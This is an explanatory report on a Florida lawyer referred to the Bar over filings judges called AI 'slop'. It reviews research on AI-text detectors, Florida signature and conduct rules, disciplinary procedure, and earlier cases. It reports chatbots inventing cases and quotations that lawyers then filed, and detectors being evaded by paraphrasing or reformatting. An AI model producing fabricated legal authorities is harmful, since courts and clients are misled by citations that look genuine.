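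The five experienced readers then judged four more batches, which brought the total to 300 articles. The AI articles in these batches came from other models, or from models that the researchers had told to paraphrase the text or avoid typical signs of AI. Russell and colleagues reported that the majority of the five misjudged only one article, an AI article they took for human. The majority did not wrongly flag any of the 150 human articles, but with a sample that size, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 2%.

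Individuals were much less reliable than the group. One experienced reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the second batch. Another missed every AI article in the last batch, where the model had instructions to sound human. The group did well partly because its members looked for different things, so one person's mistake rarely changed the group's result.

A panel of three judges is also a group, which helps. But the judges would have to resemble the study's experienced readers, and nobody has reported whether these three use chatbots for writing. Unlike the study's readers, they have presumably read many bad briefs from before chatbots existed. If these filings struck them as different from ordinary bad briefs, that is some evidence of AI use, though no one has measured how strong it is.

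A bigger difficulty is applying the readers' clues to legal filings. The inexperienced readers erred partly because they took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and both are common in lawyers' prose. The experienced readers relied most on formulaic sentences and words that models overuse, such as "crucial". They also noticed over-explanation and irrelevant detail, similar to the panel's complaint about length and focus. But they expected AI text to be grammatically clean and took small errors as a sign of a human writer. By that standard, incomprehensible prose would suggest a human writer, if anything.

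Florida judges have assumed the opposite at least once before, in the July ruling on "legal double talk" that Mealey's reported. Perhaps they meant sentences that read smoothly but made no legal sense. A chatbot can produce those, but people without legal training were writing nonsense in legal language long before 2022.

Russell and colleagues used articles of under 1,000 words, written by professional journalists or generated by models from 2024. They did not test legal writing or set out to test documents written partly by a person and partly by a model. Their results make it plausible that a judge could recognise a chatbot's unedited work, but we can't infer from them how often a judge would be wrong about a 40-page petition.

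### Do invented quotations prove it?

An invented case is better evidence of AI use than writing style is, because models easily make up a case with a plausible name, court and page number, and lawyers seldom do so by accident. In the December 2025 ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, the Second District wrote that the invented citation came "most likely" from a generative AI program, but in that passage it did not say the same of the two misquotations.

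That distinction is sensible, and Soroka's admitted error, a wrong quotation, is the weaker evidence of AI use. But AI can produce false quotations too. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* describes a California appeal in which nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court traced them to ChatGPT and three other chatbots and fined the lawyer $10,000. He did not dispute that AI was the source, but said he had not known that it often makes things up.

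Without an admission like that, a false quotation is evidence that something went wrong, but not of who did it. In *Clerk of Circuit Court and Comptroller, Hillsborough County v. Rangel* (2025), a case in Florida's Second District Court of Appeal, the fictitious quotations came in a contract paralegal's draft. The lawyer was responsible for them because he filed them, but no one could tell from the quotations alone whether he, the paralegal or a chatbot had made them up. In Soroka's case, the quotation was in one trial court filing, so even proof that AI had produced it would not show that AI wrote the petition the panel called slop.

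### Detection software

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* and similar research sort AI detectors into several kinds by method, and the differences matter for legal text.

Some detection methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer builds into its output, so it works only if the developer cooperates. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) explains that researchers have used such methods on peer reviews, government documents and court records.

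Predictability is hard to use as a test for AI in a legal filing. A motion to disqualify a judge has to recite the rule and the legal standard, and that text is predictable whoever writes it.

Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 300 articles. Pangram, a commercial classifier, caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero, also commercial, wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the human articles but caught only 85% of the AI ones, and 47% of those that the AI model was instructed to make sound human. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that measures how predictable the text is, caught 100% of plain GPT-4o articles, 57% of paraphrased ones and 23% of those written to sound human.

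Zhang and colleagues published a newer test in November 2026, with funding from a Canadian network that works on protecting courts from synthetic content. Their detector ignores a text's meaning and counts 97 features of its punctuation, spacing and formatting. They trained it on 8,000 human posts and almost as many AI texts, then tested it on 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026. Its average score was 0.983, which is the probability that it ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. This is different from the false-positive rate, which is how often the detector would flag a lawyer's own writing as AI.

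Zhang and colleagues also found that older detection methods work less well on newer models. A predictability-based detector that scored 0.97 on GPT-3.5 scored 0.87 on GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model. Their own detector scored above 0.99 on GPT-5.4 mini, but they say that simply cleaning up the text's formatting would largely defeat it. When they removed all spaces and line breaks before testing, its average score fell to 0.889.

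Court filings often get this kind of clean-up by accident. A lawyer pastes text into a word processor, applies the court's required font and spacing, and files a PDF. The word processor may also turn straight quotation marks into curly ones and hyphens into dashes, which could make human text look more like a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues used posts from Reddit and question-and-answer sites and did not test legal documents. They warn against using their detector as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

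*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research suggesting that detectors are biased against neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language, which puts them at greater risk of false accusation. It also describes evidence that detection usually depends on many features together, so a few small edits may not hide AI text.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) is the closest study to this case in subject matter. It examined 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed in American federal courts, scoring them on three stylistic indicators of AI. The threshold was set using complaints from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Nobody could have used ChatGPT for those, so flags among them show roughly how often the method flags a complaint wrongly. Among later complaints that did not use a standard court form, the net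 flagged share was 13.9%.

That figure is an estimate for a large group. Cohen-Sasson did not observe whether any particular person had used AI. With thousands of complaints, a researcher can allow for the expected number of false flags, but a judge with one flagged filing can't tell whether the flag is false.

The same idea could still help in an individual case. If Soroka filed motions before late 2022, an investigator could compare them with the recent ones. Equally long and unfocused motions from 2019 would suggest she writes this way without AI. A sudden change would be more suspicious, although a new assistant, a heavier workload or a particularly bitter case could also explain it.

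### How many human-written filings would a detector flag?

A small error rate can produce many false accusations if most filings are human-written. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court runs a detector on 10,000 filings, of which AI wrote 500. The detector catches 90% of the AI filings and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which is 190 filings.

| Invented example | Filings | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
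| AI-written | 500 | 450 |
| Human-written | 9,500 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 640 |

Of the 640 flagged filings, people would have written 190. A judge who treated every flag as proof of AI use would therefore be wrong about 30% of the time, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in 50 filings written by people.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If AI had written 3,000 of the 10,000 filings, the same detector would flag 2,700 of those and 140 human ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be wrong. Nobody knows what share of Florida lawyers' filings AI writes, so we can't say which example is closer to the truth.

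A judge who already has a good reason for suspicion, such as a citation to an invented case, starts from a higher probability of AI use than a court that screens every filing. In the example, the detector flags 90% of AI filings and 2% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 45. That is strong evidence if it is independent of the judge's other reasons for suspicion. If the same formulaic prose both made the judge suspicious and triggered the detector, the flag adds much less.

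Lawyers also file many documents. With a 2% error rate, a lawyer who wrote 100 filings without AI would have about an 87% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a lawyer whose natural style resembled a chatbot's might be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag would look like further evidence of AI use.

### Better evidence than the text

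The coverage does not suggest that the panel used an AI detector, and the research gives little reason to think it should have. If AI use had to be proved, an expert relying on detection software would face questions about its error rate. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that, under the *Daubert* standard, courts should examine how developers validated a detector, how often it fails for different groups of people and whether it is biased. American federal courts apply this standard to expert evidence, as Florida's courts have since 2019. A detector would have trouble meeting it for a Florida divorce petition, because the studies described here did not measure detectors' errors on lawyers' filings.

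The same work recommends that courts ask what the person and the machine each contributed, rather than just whether AI was used. Records would be better evidence of this than writing style. A word processor may keep earlier versions of a document, and a chatbot account may keep its conversations. Time records could show whether a lawyer spent twenty hours on a petition or one. Courts would still need to interpret these records carefully, since a large block of text that appears all at once could have come from a chatbot or from one of the lawyer's old briefs.

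Swick and Ganer write in Bloomberg Law that it is hard to prove that a lawyer had no real part in writing a document. They advise lawyers to seek sanctions only for clear and provable carelessness or deception. By that standard, the panel's strongest points against Soroka are those that anyone can check against the rules or the record.

### Which criticisms depend on AI?

Most of the panel's criticisms don't depend on whether the lawyer used AI. These include its reasons for rejecting the motion and its complaints about the length and clarity of the filings, the false quotation, the misspelled names and the 82-page response.

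Other courts have taken a similar approach. *Fla. Court Refers Atty To Bar Over Bogus Case Citations* (Arnold, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the Bar in May over a petition that appeared to be AI-generated. The court listed frivolous arguments, misstatements of the law and nonexistent cases, all of which a court can establish without knowing how the lawyer wrote the petition. In the federal appeal that Law360 reports, the judges also only suspected AI use.

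The label "AI slop" is accurate only if Soroka used AI, and so is the suggestion that she submitted the kind of "abusive AI filing" the panel warned about. If she wrote every word, those remarks were unfair to her, and they have probably harmed her reputation more than the finding that her motion was late. The panel's October remark about lawyers who "hallucinate" quotations also depends on AI use, although the error behind it is real.

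The complaint that she avoided the question of AI is harder to classify, because her silence did not make the filings any worse. But the judges had plainly raised the question and asked her to explain herself, so they could reasonably hold her silence against her.

Whether she used AI matters mainly because it bears on her honesty. If a chatbot had generated her filings, her statement to Law.com would be untrue. If she had used one for the 82-page response, she would also have disobeyed the September order. Colliander does not report that the judges accused her of either.

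Whether the lawyer used AI could also change how the Bar sees her claim about the trial judge. If a chatbot suggested the argument about the misspelled name and she filed it after a quick look, she was careless, and wrong to tell the court that she had checked every word, but she might not have known that the claim was baseless. If she built the argument herself from the transcript, as her denial implies, she is more likely to have noticed that it misspelled many other names. By denying that she used AI, she responds to the "slop" label but makes it harder to say that she overlooked the problem.

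## Which rules does a long, unfocused filing break, and what can the Florida Bar do?

No Florida rule of professional conduct specifically forbids long, rambling filings. To discipline Soroka for the filings that the Fourth District called slop, the Florida Bar will have to rely on a general rule, such as the duty of competence or the ban on frivolous claims. The Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in 2026 because of AI, but the change concerns invented and inaccurate citations. It may cover the quotation that Soroka admitted getting wrong, but not most of what the judges complained about in September.

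### What a lawyer promises by signing

Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida certifies certain things about it under rule 2.515 of the state's Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration. Until June 2026, the signer certified three things: that he or she had read the document, had "good grounds" for it to the best of his or her "knowledge, information, and belief", and was not filing it for delay.

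The promise about good grounds is fairly easy to keep because it depends on what the signer believes. Rule 11 of the federal rules is stricter. It requires a lawyer to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before signing, and factual claims must have supporting evidence or be likely to get it.

In February 2024 Mark Klingensmith, then chief judge of the Fourth District, wrote to two rules committees on behalf of Florida's appellate judges, asking them to consider new wording on AI. He had not yet seen an AI hallucination in his own court, according to Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review*. A subcommittee then discussed adding Rule 11's language to rule 2.515.

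That language would have mattered for Soroka's claim that the trial judge mocked her name. Under Rule 11, a court could ask whether a reasonable check of the transcript would have shown her that the misspellings were not evidence of mockery, whereas Florida's wording lets her reply that she believed the claim.

### The changes of 2026

In February 2026, the circuit courts in Broward and Miami-Dade counties began requiring filers to disclose whether a document was AI-generated and to certify that it was accurate. Jax Daily Record's *Appellate court makes ruling in case involving AI* lists the possible penalties for ignoring the requirement, from striking the document to contempt or a disciplinary referral. Several other circuits adopted their own orders, so a lawyer's duties depended on the county.

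On 28 May the Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders with one statewide rule. *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) added a fourth promise to the signatures of lawyers and self-represented litigants, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If the promise is false, a court can impose sanctions after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case and making the signer pay costs or the other side's legal fees.

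The same day, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz signed administrative order AOSC26-12, which bars courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements by local order, court policy, judicial practice or "other means". Courts may still warn people about AI and about the penalties for inaccurate filings. The order and the amendment both took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 15 June 2026. The justices had not first published the amendment for comment, so they accepted comments until 11 August.

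Florida's courts therefore no longer have a general rule that filers must say how they wrote a document. A lawyer can have a chatbot draft an entire filing without saying so, provided the authorities are real and the lawyer keeps the other promises.

The Broward order could still matter if Soroka filed something AI-generated in the divorce case between February and mid-June, because she would have had to disclose it. She denies using AI to generate filings.

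AOSC26-12 also gives her a possible reply to the October complaint that she avoided the question of AI. She could argue that the Fourth District held her silence against her at a time when Florida courts could not make filers disclose AI use. I expect that argument to fail, because the justices were trying to end a patchwork of standing requirements, and nothing suggests they meant to stop judges from questioning one lawyer about one set of filings. But "other means" is a broad phrase, so her lawyer could reasonably raise the point. The September ban on using AI for her response is easier to defend, because it applied to one document and did not require disclosure or certification.

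### Does the new promise cover slop?

A lawyer could keep the new promise and still file a 60-page petition that cites forty genuine cases, quotes each one correctly and never makes a relevant point. The promise does not cover relevance, length or clarity. The justices were worried about "fabricated or 'hallucinated' authorities", and a promise that an opponent can check in a legal database is a sensible answer to that problem, but it does little to prevent padding.

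A real case that does not support the lawyer's argument may or may not count as "accurately cited." The Florida Supreme Court did not define the phrase, which could mean only that the name, volume and page are right, or that the case stands for what the lawyer says it does.

The new promise applies better to Soroka's erroneous quotation. On any ordinary reading, a lawyer who attributes a long passage to a court that never wrote it has not cited the decision accurately. The promise about citations is also not limited to the signer's knowledge and belief, so an honest mistake would still break it, though a judge might well reduce the penalty. But it covers only documents filed since 15 June 2026, so the date of that trial-court filing matters.

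The older promises are also relevant to the September criticism. The panel called her motion frivolous, which comes close to saying that it lacked good grounds. Proving that she filed it for delay would take evidence of her purpose, because any attempt to remove a judge can hold up a case. She says she read every word, so she most clearly claims to have kept the promise about reading the document.

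### What the Bar would have to prove

The Bar disciplines lawyers mainly under the Rules of Professional Conduct. These six seem the most relevant to Soroka's case:

| Rule | What the Bar must prove | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 4-1.1, competence | The work lacked the knowledge, skill, thoroughness or preparation that the case reasonably required | None specified |
| 4-3.1, frivolous claims | A claim or issue had no non-frivolous basis in law and fact | None specified, but a good-faith argument for changing the law is allowed |
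| 4-3.3, candour to the court | The lawyer made a false statement of fact or law to a court, or failed to correct a material one | Actual knowledge, which the Bar can prove from the circumstances |
| 4-8.2(a), statements about judges | The lawyer made a false statement about a judge's qualifications or integrity | Knowledge or reckless disregard for the truth |
| 4-8.4(c), dishonesty | The lawyer's conduct involved dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation, in or out of court | Deliberate or knowing conduct |
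| 4-8.4(d), administration of justice | The lawyer's conduct in legal practice harmed the administration of justice | None specified in general |

Incompetence is the obvious charge for unintelligible prose. The judges wrote in October that no competent lawyer should file a submission like Soroka's, and the Bar would not have to show that she meant any harm. But the duty is to represent a client competently, so bar counsel (the Bar's own lawyers) would need to explain how the writing served her client badly. A motion that was late and hard to follow would help show this. Because lawyers often file weak motions, the charge would be stronger if her other cases showed the same faults.

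The frivolous-claims rule probably comes closest to addressing the "scattershot" complaint. Under *Rule 4-3.1 — Meritorious Claims and Contentions*, a lawyer may not "assert or controvert an issue" without a proper basis. The test applies to each issue as well as to the whole case, so a good argument on one issue doesn't excuse frivolous arguments on others. The rule doesn't cover padding such as accurate but irrelevant background, which raises no frivolous issue.

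Soroka's best answer to both charges is that she was fighting for her client. In the preamble to its *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the Florida Bar says an advocate "zealously asserts the client's position", though it also calls lawyers officers of the legal system. A lawyer can justify including a weak argument because she may lose the chance to make it later, but that risk doesn't excuse making it incomprehensibly.

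The candour rule concerns what she told the courts. Bar counsel could charge her over her claim that the trial judge mocked her, the false quotation and her assurance that she checks every word. The Bar would have to show that she knew each statement was false when she made it. She also had a duty to correct any material false statement. She admitted the false quotation to the Fourth District, but it appeared in a trial court filing, and the Bar would want to know whether she corrected it there too.

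The candour rule does not cover her statement to Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings, because a news site is not a court. The dishonesty rule could cover the statement if it were untrue, but no one has shown that it is.

Rule 4-8.2(a) may be the easiest rule to apply to the accusation against the trial judge, because the Bar can win by proving recklessness. The Florida Supreme Court has long asked whether the lawyer had an objectively reasonable factual basis for the statement. Misspellings in a draft transcript that also misspelled nine other people's names look like a poor basis. Soroka has a better one if she heard the judge mispronounce her name in court, though she would still need a reason to think it was mockery. Bar counsel would also have to argue that mocking a lawyer's name bears on a judge's integrity. Lawyers have to accuse judges of bias to file disqualification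 motions, and fear of discipline could deter some who have a real complaint, which is a good reason to apply the rule cautiously to these motions.

Rule 4-8.4(d) is broad enough to cover slop more or less directly. The September panel used nearly the same words as the rule when it warned that abusive AI filings undermine "the administration of justice". But almost any bad filing wastes some of a court's time, so bar counsel would have to explain why these filings were bad enough to be misconduct.

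Even if none of these rules fits, lawyers can still face discipline for anything "unlawful or contrary to honesty and justice", as the grounds listed in the Bar's *Rules of Discipline* (2026) are not exhaustive. That provision would fit a deliberate attempt to overwhelm an opponent with paperwork better than it would fit bad writing.

### What the appellate judges could do themselves

The Fourth District could punish Soroka without the Bar. Under appellate rule 9.410, judges can sanction anyone who breaks the appellate rules or files something frivolous or in bad faith, after giving ten days' notice. The September panel gave her ten days. Because a filing only has to be frivolous, the judges could have fined her for a hopeless petition without deciding whether she was honest. The sanctions available under the rule are almost the same as those in the new version of rule 2.515.

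Section 57.105 of the Florida Statutes also lets a court award legal fees to the winning side when the loser's claim had no support in fact or law. The loser's lawyer ordinarily pays half of the award if he or she knew, or should have known, that the claim was baseless. A trial judge has to find bad faith to make a lawyer pay under the court's inherent powers, which don't depend on a statute or rule.

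In March 2026, the Fourth District cited appellate rule 9.210(c), which covers the contents of answer briefs, when it warned a self-represented litigant about "future unchecked use of artificial intelligence". Judges were already applying ordinary brief-writing rules to AI errors before the citation promise existed.

### Ethics Opinion 24-1

The Florida Bar's Board of Governors approved Ethics Opinion 24-1 on 19 January 2024. The opinion allows lawyers to use generative AI if they protect clients' confidential information, do accurate and competent work, bill honestly and follow the rules on advertising. Lawyers have to check an AI system's work much as they would check an assistant's, and they remain responsible for the result.

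The opinion is not binding, according to Florida Bar News. Bar counsel would have to charge a lawyer with breaking an underlying rule, such as competence, rather than with violating the opinion itself. The opinion can still help the Bar, because a lawyer would struggle to claim in 2026 that nobody had warned the profession about chatbots.

The Bar also sought changes to the conduct rules. In *In re Amendments to Rules Regulating the Florida Bar – Chapter 4* (2024), the Florida Supreme Court considered a petition covering competence, diligence, confidentiality and the supervision of staff, among other subjects. The AI material was in the comments to the rules, and comments are also guidance. So the duties most relevant to Soroka predate chatbots.

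### From referral to judgment

At intake, bar counsel checks whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would be a violation that deserves discipline, and can close the matter if it would not. Members of the public must sign complaints under penalty of perjury, but the Bar can open a file on its own when it has information suggesting a violation. The Florida Supreme Court amended the separate rule on judges' referrals, effective 27 October 2025. According to CaseMine's *Due Process Recalibrated in Florida Bar Discipline*, the court wanted the rule to cover only information that judges acquire in the course of their work. The October opinion should easily qualify, because the judges were describing documents from their own case.

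If the matter passes intake, bar counsel investigates. The Florida Bar can subpoena witnesses and documents, so an investigator could ask for drafts, time records or chatbot conversations, subject to the usual protections for clients' secrets. Soroka also has less room to avoid the Bar's questions than she had in her response to the court, because lawyers generally have to answer them. The Miami Herald's *Rape, shooting a brother and bungling AI among reasons Miami metro attorneys disciplined* describes a Coral Gables lawyer who was already suspended for ignoring such inquiries when she was disbarred.

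The judges' opinions are a useful starting point for the Bar, but under its rules, findings in a civil case are "not necessarily binding" in disciplinary proceedings. The October panel wrote that Soroka appears to concede knowingly making a false claim. The Bar may rely on that reasoning, but she can contest it.

After investigating, bar counsel can dismiss the case or send it to a grievance committee, a local panel of at least three people, at least a third of whom must be nonlawyers. A Bar official quoted in Jax Daily Record's *Attorney discipline* compared the committees to a grand jury because they decide whether to bring charges, not whether the lawyer is guilty. An amendment by the Supreme Court of Florida has required a majority vote for all committee decisions since 16 February 2026.

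The committee decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reason to believe the lawyer is guilty of misconduct that justifies discipline. If it finds none, the case ends, sometimes with a letter of advice, which does not count as discipline. According to *Florida's Lawyer Discipline*, the committee can also recommend an admonishment or diversion to a training programme. If it finds probable cause, bar counsel prepares a formal complaint, though a member of the Board of Governors can review the decision first.

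The formal complaint goes to the Florida Supreme Court, which has a judge appointed as referee to hold a trial. At trial, bar counsel must prove the charges by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than "more likely than not", which is enough in most civil cases, but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The referee then reports to the Supreme Court on guilt and recommends a penalty.

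The Florida Supreme Court makes the final decision, and either side can ask it to review the referee's report. Both sides did so in a case covered in The Florida Channel's *2/5/26 Florida Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (2026). The lawyer contested his guilt and the proposed penalty, while the Bar wanted a longer suspension. The justices usually accept a referee's findings of fact if enough evidence supports them, but they are freer to choose the penalty.

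### How long it takes and what the public sees

An old Florida Bar flow chart, posted online by the Florida Department of Health, allows four months for the staff investigation, six for the grievance committee and six for the trial. If each stage took the full time in Soroka's case, the trial stage would end around February 2028. The chart sets no limit for the Supreme Court.

Actual cases vary a lot in how long they take. In one unrelated case before the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), the Bar filed its complaint on 29 May 2025, the referee held the hearing on guilt in November, and the report followed on 3 February 2026. This took about eight months, not counting any time before the complaint.

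A much slower case also began with an appellate ruling, a First District order from February 2021. In April 2024, the lawyer was still arguing that the charges should be dismissed. According to a transcript published by Florida Bulldog (2024), the defence complained that the Bar's first two notices had described the conduct under investigation only by mentioning the First District's order. This could matter in Soroka's case too, because the October opinion criticises her for several things and the Bar will have to tell her which it considers misconduct.

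The Bar keeps a case confidential during the investigation and the grievance committee stage, with some exceptions. When a matter is already public knowledge, as this one is, the Bar will confirm its status to anyone who asks specifically about it. The lawyer and the complainant can normally discuss the case. Judges can also ask the Bar for the status of a confidential case, so the Fourth District could check on this one directly.

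The file becomes public when the committee finds probable cause or when the case ends without that finding. If the Bar clears Soroka, people will be able to find out, though the news will probably get less attention than the referral did. She must tell her law firm in writing within 15 days of learning that the Bar has opened a disciplinary file.

### The possible penalties

The Florida Bar's rules provide for these outcomes if a lawyer is guilty of misconduct:

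- An admonishment is the mildest penalty and is available only for minor misconduct. If a grievance committee recommends it, the lawyer also pays $1,250.
- Probation usually lasts between six months and five years. Conditions can include extra training or having another lawyer supervise the work.
- A public reprimand appears in the published law reports, and the lawyer may have to appear in person to receive it.
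- Suspension for a fixed term can last up to three years. After 90 days or less the lawyer returns automatically, but after a longer suspension he or she must prove rehabilitation.
- Disbarment ends the lawyer's membership of the Bar, normally for at least five years and sometimes permanently.

A lawyer can also give up the licence instead of fighting the charges. This is called disciplinary revocation, and the Bar treats it as equivalent to disbarment.

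In less serious cases, the Bar can use diversion, which isn't a disciplinary penalty. The lawyer takes a course to improve their practice, and the Bar closes the file. If the main problem turns out to be that Soroka writes too much and edits too little, a course and some supervision would address it more directly than a suspension.

Most cases that reach the Supreme Court nevertheless end in suspension. The Florida Bar's *Supreme Court Disciplines 8 Attorneys* (2026) summarises one month's orders for a bar of more than 115,000 members. Six lawyers received new suspensions, one received a reprimand and one lost their licence. Suspension may be less common among complaints overall, because bar counsel and the committees can close weaker cases before the justices see them.

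### What earlier AI cases led to

Thomas Neusom, a Fort Lauderdale lawyer, is the clearest Florida example of discipline in a case involving AI errors. In August 2023, a federal magistrate judge in Fort Myers referred him to the court's grievance committee, which found invented cases in one of his filings. He told the committee that he "may have used artificial intelligence" and had not been able to check the citations. LawNext's *Federal Court Suspends Florida Attorney Over Filing Fabricated Cases Hallucinated by AI* (2024) reports that the court suspended him for a year on 8 March 2024. The Florida Supreme Court then suspended him from all Florida practice for two years, starting on 15 February 2025.

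In *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026), Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, warns against treating two years as the standard penalty for AI hallucinations. He points out that the referee found much more than bad citations. Neusom had ignored court orders, missed his own disciplinary hearing, and filed a bankruptcy petition in bad faith to stop an eviction. The case for discipline was already strong, and the invented cases added to it.

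According to the Miami Herald, the referee in Neusom's case noted that one of his filings "simply re-argued and re-stated the same grounds" that the court had already found deficient in an order to show cause. The Fourth District made much the same complaint about Soroka's 82-page response. But nothing in the coverage suggests that she has ignored court orders, invented cases or filed anything comparable to the bankruptcy petition.

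Neusom's misconduct was also easier for the Bar to prove. Florida treats a final disciplinary judgment from another jurisdiction, including a federal court, as conclusive proof of misconduct. The Fourth District's October opinion is not conclusive proof, because the court was not conducting a disciplinary trial.

Artigliere wants judges and disciplinary bodies to consider four things before deciding on a penalty: what the lawyer intended, how the work was checked, how the lawyer responded when the error came to light, and what harm it did or could have done. He accepts there is an argument for severe penalties, since checking a citation takes little effort and false ones waste other people's time and money. But he thinks a fine and a reprimand would be enough to change most lawyers' behaviour.

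Soroka's case is mixed on those criteria. Her intentions are in dispute, and her description of her checking is hard to reconcile with the false quotation. She admitted that error, which helps her, though Artigliere would presumably give her less credit for defending everything else. The other side may have been harmed by having to pay a lawyer to deal with her filings, but no one has published a figure.

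There are few other Florida outcomes to compare. Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) reports that referrals over unchecked AI research are becoming more common, and gives the Second District's December 2025 ruling in *Russell v. Mells* as an example. Further referrals followed in May, July and August 2026. I have found no published disciplinary result from any of these referrals, but the process takes so long that we can infer little from that about whether the Bar considers them serious.

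Outside Florida, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she was dishonest about citing four invented cases, neglected clients and made false statements to courts. Like Neusom, she received a severe penalty after a good deal of other misconduct, so neither case is a reliable guide to how a lawyer would be punished mainly for slop.

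### Why intent matters

In October 2026, the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the lawyer who blamed PACER for a missed hearing. According to Law360, the justices found only that he "may have been" sincerely confused. When the Bar has to prove knowledge by clear and convincing evidence, a realistic possibility of an honest mistake can be enough for the lawyer to prevail, without proof that the mistake was honest.

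Soroka could use the same defence against a charge that she knowingly lied about the trial judge, but her assurance that she checks every word would make that defence harder to believe. A referee who found her explanation plausible might acquit her on that charge even if they thought the argument was terrible.

Sincerity would help her less with the other charges. A lawyer can sincerely believe in a frivolous argument, and most incompetent work is unintentional. For an accusation against a judge, the Bar can prove recklessness instead of knowledge. So bar counsel could drop every charge that requires proof of knowledge and still have a case about the quality of her work.

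That choice would also affect the penalty. Under the Bar's rules, misconduct that involves dishonesty is not minor except in unusual circumstances, which normally rules out an admonishment or diversion. Without dishonesty, both become easier to reach, but the Bar would still have to consider whether her filings injured the legal system, because misconduct that does so is not normally treated as minor either. The September panel's remarks about clogged dockets could count against her on that question, even if nobody proves that she used AI.

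## How have Florida courts treated comparable filings?

Soroka was at least the seventh lawyer in under fourteen months whom Florida judges referred to the Bar in a case of suspected AI use. Each of the other six had cited at least one case that did not exist, or did not exist under the reference they gave. The Fourth District's September complaint about Soroka was different, so the earlier rulings are only a partial guide to hers.

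The table compares those six lawyers with two people who represented themselves and whom the Fourth District barred from filing without a lawyer. All the rulings are from Florida's state appellate courts except *Doc App v. Leafwell*, a federal case between two companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *As Colossal a Collection of Excuses and Projection* (2025) excerpts that ruling at length. The details of *Avery v. Beauzil* come from Perez's *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (2026) and from Rumberger.

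| Ruling | Who filed | What was wrong | Response to the court | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rangel*, Second District, 29 August 2025 | Lawyer | One nonexistent case, false quotations from 14 cases, nine misstated rulings | Full admission and apology | Referral |
| *Doc App v. Leafwell*, federal trial court, 26 November 2025 | Lawyer | Nonexistent and irrelevant cases, false quotations | Denied misconduct and asked the judge to sanction the other side | Referral, other side's fees, duty to show the order to his client and in new cases |
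| *Russell v. Mells*, Second District, 10 December 2025 | Lawyer | One nonexistent case, two misquotations | Admitted poor checking but played down the errors | Referral |
| *Avery v. Beauzil*, Fourth District, 27 May 2026 | Self-represented litigant | False citations, misleading arguments | Relied on disability law to justify using AI | Ban on filing without a lawyer |
| *Eclectic Synergy*, Fourth District, 27 May 2026 | Lawyer | One nonexistent case, misused cases, frivolous arguments | Blamed a "transcription error" | Referral |
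| *JMOR Properties*, Fourth District, 12 August 2026 | Lawyer | One nonexistent case, misused cases | Admitted using AI and said he had filed the wrong draft | Referral |
| *Capital Standard*, Second District, 21 August 2026 | Lawyer | 46 false or inaccurate citations and quotations | Ignored the order for over a month | Referral, $1,500 fine, other side's fees |
| Willie Joe Jones, Fourth District, 18 November 2026 | Self-represented litigant, a disbarred lawyer | More than 70 documents, many allegedly AI-generated | Not reported | Ban on filing without a lawyer |

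### Lawyers who admitted their errors

The lawyer in *Rangel* took on an appeal for free, realised he knew little about appellate work and paid a freelance paralegal to help with the brief. He filed the draft without looking up the cases in it. In April 2025 his opponent's reply brief listed the misrepresented rulings and invented quotations, but he didn't read it. He learned of the problem in July, when the judges ordered him to produce copies of fifteen cited authorities with the supporting passages highlighted.

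He then hired a lawyer, admitted everything, apologised, and suggested legal training and 100 hours of unpaid work as a penalty. The Florida Second District Court of Appeal referred him to the Bar instead, and cited his admissions as part of the proof. But the judges did not fine him, and they let him file a new brief, with his opponent's consent, so his client would not suffer for his mistakes.

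The judges did not expressly find that AI had written the brief. They warned about AI in general terms, and the passages they quoted from his answer do not mention it. Yet in December, Lucas (2025), writing for the same court in *Russell v. Mells*, said the lawyer had relied on AI "to essentially write his appellate brief". Other judges may similarly come to cite Soroka's case as an AI case, whether or not anyone establishes that she used AI.

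The lawyer in *JMOR Properties* was more open about AI. He told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he normally has AI software research and draft a document, then checks every citation and revises the text. He said that this time he had removed the false citations but filed the uncorrected draft by mistake. He also pointed out false citations that the judges' order had not listed. The judges referred him anyway, because filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to check what he filed.

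To support his account, he gave the judges the version he had meant to file, but this made matters worse because it left out a long line of rulings, going back to at least 1979, under which the court had no power to hear his petition. The judges wrote that even if he was telling the truth, he had fallen short of the duty of competence. Robert Gross sat on both this panel and Soroka's, so at least one of the judges who criticised her in September had just dealt with a lawyer who openly drafts with AI.

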